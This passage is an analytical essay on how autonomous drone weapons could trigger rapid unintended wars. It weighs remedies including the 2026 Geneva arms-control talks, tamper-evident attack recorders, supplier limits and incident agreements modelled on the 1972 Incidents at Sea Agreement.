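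Clausewitz mocked the idea that civilised governments could make war by pure calculation, and would eventually need no soldiers and settle everything by "a kind of algebraic action". He argued that even a war that does not begin in hatred will produce it. A 2025 article from the Carnegie Endowment similarly objects that modern automated targeting treats war as entirely calculable.

In the hour-long war, the risk of casualties does little to restrain leaders beforehand, because nobody expects a clash between drones to kill anyone. By one o'clock 300 people are dead, and each public believes that the other country attacked without provocation. A leader who wants to stop must now explain why those deaths will go unanswered. Expecting the deaths would have restrained the government, but once they have happened, they push it towards revenge. This restraint is unreliable in general, because Ukraine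 and Russia have suffered terrible losses in a war full of drones. Replacing soldiers at the front does not remove people from the places that drones can reach.

### The commander's responsibility

Military command includes setting the mission, deciding what force is acceptable and giving soldiers a reason to fight. Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI can offer little help with setting the mission and cannot take over the job of motivating soldiers. They expect even junior soldiers to need more political sense, along with enough technical skill to reprogram equipment when something unexpected happens.

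In the hour-long war, no junior soldier has time to reprogram anything, and neither admiral gives an order after noon. Someone could still be responsible for the 300 deaths, because armies already hold people responsible for choices they made before an attack. An officer who lays a minefield near a village is to blame when a child steps on a mine, even if the officer was asleep at the time.

The same reasoning applies to whoever put the swarms close together, approved the rule for attacking ports and accepted the known rate of false alarms. An investigator would ask what the tests had shown, who had seen the results and whether anyone had objected. The commander is therefore still responsible, but for the settings and the deployment rather than the shot.

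Responsibility is also divided among more people. The admiral chose where to send the swarm, a minister approved the rule, and engineers set the threshold for recognising a rocket. Each could say that the war would not have happened without the others. Commanders have to explain their decisions, sometimes to a court martial. If nobody can explain why the software identified something as a rocket, a court can still ask whether it was reasonable to rely on such software.

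### A war that no leader chose

Clausewitz argued that policymakers can still influence a war after starting it, because real wars last long enough for them to steer. He called it radically false to see war as a pure discharge of violence that they set off and then cannot influence, like a mine that can explode only in the direction its makers arranged. His argument depends on how long wars last, so it would not hold for a sufficiently fast war, such as one lasting an hour.

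But speed alone would not make such a war unpolitical. If A had planned the exchange to seize an island while B was in confusion, the war would serve a clear political aim, even if no human did anything after noon. If both governments had instead announced their rules in advance to deter an attack, the war would be a failed policy, much as a threat fails when the other side ignores it and the government has to carry it out.

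The war in the strait is different because neither government was using it to obtain anything, and neither could adjust the violence to what the dispute was worth. Their policies did cause the war, since they chose the weapons, the positions and the rules. In Clausewitz's terms, it had a political origin but was not a political instrument. His claim that war is a political instrument therefore fails here. Mattis's garage door does not solve the problem, because whoever opened the door did not do so in order to fight this war.

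Governments have previously found themselves in wars they did not choose, as Japan's did in Manchuria in 1931. The officers who started that war had a purpose, so a rival could have tried to bargain with them or frighten them, but at 12:03 in the strait neither side has anyone to bargain with.

By one o'clock, each government must decide whether to call the attack a mistake, claim that it was deliberate, demand compensation or send its army. Country A might even pretend it meant to attack, to avoid looking incompetent. From then on the war has political aims again, and deterrence can work because there are leaders who fear what comes next. Most of Clausewitz's theory applies to this second hour of the war. But if the software controlled nuclear weapons during the first hour and could launch them, there might be no governments left to decide anything.

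## Measures to reduce the danger

Governments could reduce the risk of AI weapons leading to war by limiting who can get them, protecting their own forces so that a surprise attack would gain little, requiring people to approve attacks, or agreeing in advance how to stop a clash. Diplomats have put most of their effort into human approval, the subject of treaty talks in Geneva. Some of the other measures need no treaty, and a few need no cooperation from the enemy.

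### Limits on the spread of weapons

Export controls slow the spread of a weapon by making it or its parts harder to buy. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an understanding among 35 countries, places its strictest limits on missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. A quadcopter with a few hundred grams of explosive is far below that threshold. Governments can also restrict small computers and sensors, but Russia got Nvidia's computer modules despite sanctions, and civilian manufacturers need the same parts for robots. Violations are usually discovered only when someone examines the wreckage of a drone that failed to explode.

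Encryption would do more to protect software. If an army encrypts the target-recognition program on its drones, an armed group that recovers one cannot simply copy the program. Armies have their own reasons to encrypt their software, so this measure needs no agreement. But it would make investigations harder. Experts could read the computers in the drones that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia only because they were unencrypted.

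### Shelters and distance

A country that builds shelters for its aircraft or spreads its drones over many sites makes a surprise attack on them less worthwhile, much as submarines do for nuclear forces. It can do this alone, and it has no reason to hide the shelters because it wants rivals to see that an attack would fail. The main obstacles are the cost and the difficulty of staying in contact with dispersed drones.

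Rivals can also agree to keep their drones apart. In September 2018, North and South Korea agreed to keep drones at least 10 kilometres from their border in the west and 15 kilometres in the east. In the east, this leaves 30 kilometres between the two sides' drones, which a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour needs nine minutes to cross. That gives people time to find out what is happening. Radar can reveal a violation without anyone inspecting software.

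The Korean agreement failed even though violations could be seen. Five North Korean drones crossed into the South in December 2022, and by June 2024 both sides had abandoned the deal. A similar agreement would be harder to reach for a disputed strait, because the two countries would first have to agree where to draw the boundary.

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, one of which bans blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November, had to decide what to do next about these weapons.

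Most parties wanted to start negotiating legally binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft within a year. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a longer timetable, with 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028. Britain, Germany and France preferred to leave open whether the result would be binding.

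Counts of support for a treaty on autonomous weapons vary with the question asked. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count halfway through the conference and includes states that were only open to negotiating a treaty. The campaign puts worldwide support at 130 countries. In October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, but such a vote commits a government to much less than a treaty would.

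*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker over the week. Løvold works for Lex International Fund, which supports a treaty.

| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate for 2024–2026 | "Consider and formulate" | Elements of an instrument, with its legal nature left open |
| Schialer's proposal, October 2026 | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
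| 21 November, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Adopted later that morning | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument, with its legal nature left open |

The conference gave this task to the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which will work on it in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, states will decide only after the drafting whether to adopt a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

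The new mandate goes somewhat further than the old one because it lets the experts draft a whole instrument instead of just its elements. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a "significant step forward". But the mandate doesn't commit anyone to binding rules, and a single country could still block them in 2028. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

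### Why Russia and the United States objected

Russia had argued against new restrictions before the conference. In October Oleg Postnikov, who heads the foreign ministry's arms-control department, said that existing international law was sufficient and further bans were unjustified (Vesti.ru, 2026). In November Russia called new restrictions premature (RT, 2026). During the talks, it also cited an earlier paper in which it had asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and defence interests.

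The Russian delegation objected most stubbornly to particular words, reportedly rejecting "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised the delegation to accept "negotiations" of any kind. These objections explain the final changes to the text, but the public still doesn't know what limits, if any, Russia might accept.

The United States gave fuller reasons in a working paper of 4 November, described in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). It argued that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, that nobody has established that they are inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. It also argued that voluntary rules would be quicker to adopt and update, and would avoid a separate set of laws that applied only to the countries that ratified a treaty. It proposed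 five more years of expert work towards a non-binding text.

Some of this is persuasive. Software that corrected the crew of the USS *Vincennes* might have saved 290 people, and technology changes faster than treaties do. But humanitarian law governs how countries fight, not how easily a war starts, so existing law could protect civilians adequately and still do little about flash wars. For example, two swarms could destroy each other at sea without harming a civilian or breaking any rule about targets, and still draw their governments into a war.

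Supporters of a treaty also concentrate on civilians. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The first ban would not apply to drones that attack only other drones, but the second might, because neither side in the strait can predict how its software will interact with the enemy's. To prevent flash wars, a treaty would have to apply the second ban's standard to pairs of rival systems, which is much harder than applying it to one weapon on a test range.

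### Arguments for and against a ban

A ban would be hard to verify, because an owner could change a drone's software after an inspection. Supporters reply that countries accept other rules they cannot fully verify, such as those against targeting civilians, because the rules give officers, courts and allies a standard to judge by. That is a good reason to have a rule, but it is less reassuring to an admiral who could lose a fleet if the enemy cheated.

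Militaries also say they need autonomy, for example to stop a missile that arrives within 30 seconds or to attack despite jamming. Many treaty supporters would partly accept this. The draft that states discussed in September combined prohibitions with regulations, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged them to keep that structure. A treaty could permit automatic guns that fire at incoming missiles but prohibit swarms that search a city for people. The sharpest disagreement is over drones that attack military targets after losing contact with their operators, which Russia and Ukraine have strong reasons to want.

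Unequal compliance is the most serious of the three problems for a ban meant to prevent war. If country A waits for human approval while country B secretly doesn't, A may lose the first battle. A treaty that Russia, Israel and the United States refused to join would also leave out the militaries most likely to fight such a battle. Campaigners say a treaty outside the CCW would still discourage other buyers and make the weapons less respectable.

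Earlier treaties support both sides. CCW members banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and the ban has largely held. But armies had other ways to disable soldiers, so they gave up little. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines greatly reduced the trade in them, even though Russia, China and the United States never joined. In 2025, however, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, moved to leave the treaty. Governments seem to keep such promises most easily when they don't expect to need the weapon.

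### Keeping records in a glass box

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed verifying how militaries use weapons instead of what the weapons can do. A tamper-resistant recorder would store what the operator saw and did before and during each attack. They called it a "glass box", by analogy with an aircraft's black box.

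The military could keep the recording secret but give an international body its hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one pixel would produce a different hash. If somebody later questioned an attack, inspectors could ask for the recording, calculate its hash again and compare the two hashes to see whether anyone had altered the recording.

Inspectors could watch a random sample of the recordings instead of all of them. Suppose a country carried out 10,000 attacks, and 5 percent of the recordings showed that nobody had approved the target. A sample of 50 would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one of these. If the proportion were 1 percent, the chance would be about 40 percent, so inspectors would be much better at detecting a policy of cheating than an occasional violation.

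A hash cannot show whether the original recording was misleading. An army could film an officer pressing a button after two seconds of thought, or carry out some attacks with drones that had no recorder. A recorder on the drone would have to send its data before the drone exploded, and one kept with the operator would miss whatever happened after the radio link broke.

The glass box could also help in a crisis. If sun glint caused a clash, country A could show country B the sensor data that had misled its software. B might suspect a forgery, but if A had deposited a hash of the data within seconds of the first shot, B could check that nobody had invented the data afterwards. This would help only if A was willing to reveal how its software worked, and it would probably not help in the first five minutes.

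### Declarations and the US-China talks

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is a voluntary alternative to a treaty. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The endorsing countries agree to test their systems, train users to avoid automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version does not.

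The declaration doesn't provide for inspections or define how much testing or training is enough. Postnikov also objects to the idea of "responsible use" behind such efforts, which he believes Western countries are using to impose rules that suit only themselves (Monavista, 2026). The declaration may therefore do more to improve practice among countries that already trust each other than to reassure rivals.

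Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments said in published summaries that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it left out Russia. It covered only the decision itself, so a country could keep to it and still let AI filter the warnings its leaders relied on. Foreign governments would also find it hard to tell if a country broke it.

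The talks between Donald Trump and Xi in 2026 were broader but produced less in writing. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained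 this agreement.

Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but "involved" in his claim could mean approving each shot or approving a deployment weeks earlier. China's phrase is just as broad, since it doesn't mention weapons. A commander on either side could not tell from these statements whether a swarm may return fire on its own.

### Limits set by suppliers

A company that sells AI to a military can set its own limits. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over fully autonomous lethal weapons has tested this approach. The company is still in court challenging its designation as a supply-chain risk.

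The dispute has revealed some weaknesses of such limits. Anthropic's chief executive did not know what role Claude had played in the Minab strike, and a company cannot tell whether a military is keeping to the contract without seeing how it uses the product. The Pentagon can also buy from a less demanding company. And a self-guided drone does not need a large language model, because a much smaller vision program can recognise a truck.

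Suppliers have more influence over software that only they can provide and that runs on computers they control, because they can refuse a use, watch for violations or cut off access. They have much less influence after delivering a product, as Nvidia found with computers that resellers sold on to Russia. Refusing to sell also does not restrict foreign militaries that build their own systems. Pentagon officials object that an unelected company would be deciding how a democratic government may fight. Anthropic's defenders can reply that any company may decline to sell for a particular purpose.

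### Agreements about incidents

Incident agreements let rivals keep their weapons but are meant to stop encounters between their forces from escalating. The main model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of near misses and collisions between their warships. The two navies promised to signal their intentions when manoeuvring near each other, to warn of dangerous exercises, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. Officers from both sides also met each year to discuss what had gone wrong.

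The agreement covered behaviour that each captain could see from the bridge, not the number of ships or missiles either navy had, so neither side needed inspectors. It also gave officers a routine way to complain before a dispute reached their presidents.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Countries would agree on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other and how to share information when something went wrong. This could reduce the risk of accidental escalation and make it clearer whether a machine's behaviour reflected a government's intentions.

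In the strait, such an agreement might require the swarms to stay five kilometres apart, forbid them from flying directly at a ship, and require a warning signal before they changed formation. These rules are easier to write into software than "avoid provoking the enemy", and each side could use radar to check whether the other was following them. The agreement would make frightening encounters less frequent, but it would not lower the error rate in each one, because software that kept the required distance might still mistake sunlight for a rocket.

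The 1972 agreement also shows that such rules cannot settle disputes over who has the right to be in an area. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. The Americans believed they had a right to sail there, and the Soviet Union disagreed. If A and B each claimed the strait, either could say that the other's swarm had no right to be there, however carefully it flew.

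A channel for discussing military incidents works only if both sides answer, and governments sometimes refuse to answer in order to show anger. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The next month, Russian fighter jets dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and one of them hit its propeller. The drone crashed, but nobody died, and the American and Russian defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day.

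A call could come too late for the first minute of a flash war, even if someone answers it immediately. It could still help an admiral decide what to do in the fifth minute, or a president decide whether to retaliate. The channel announced in September 2026 could serve this purpose if it connected military officers at any hour, but the announcement alone doesn't show that it does.

Rivals could slow the first minute of fighting by limiting how strongly their software returns fire. No outside body could halt the fighting the way a stock exchange can halt trading, so each side would have to write the limit into its own weapons. If both sides' software returned at most one shot for every two it received, an opening burst of ten shots would lead to no more than about 20 shots in total, including the first ten. If it returned nine shots for every ten, the total would be about 100.

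A limit could work even if only one side adopted it. Suppose A's software fires ten shots by mistake and then returns half a shot for each one it receives, while B's software returns 1.5. Each full round multiplies the fire by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so the exchange ends after about 100 shots. But A would fire about 40 of them and B about 60, and A's admirals would have to accept that disadvantage before they knew whether the attack was a mistake.
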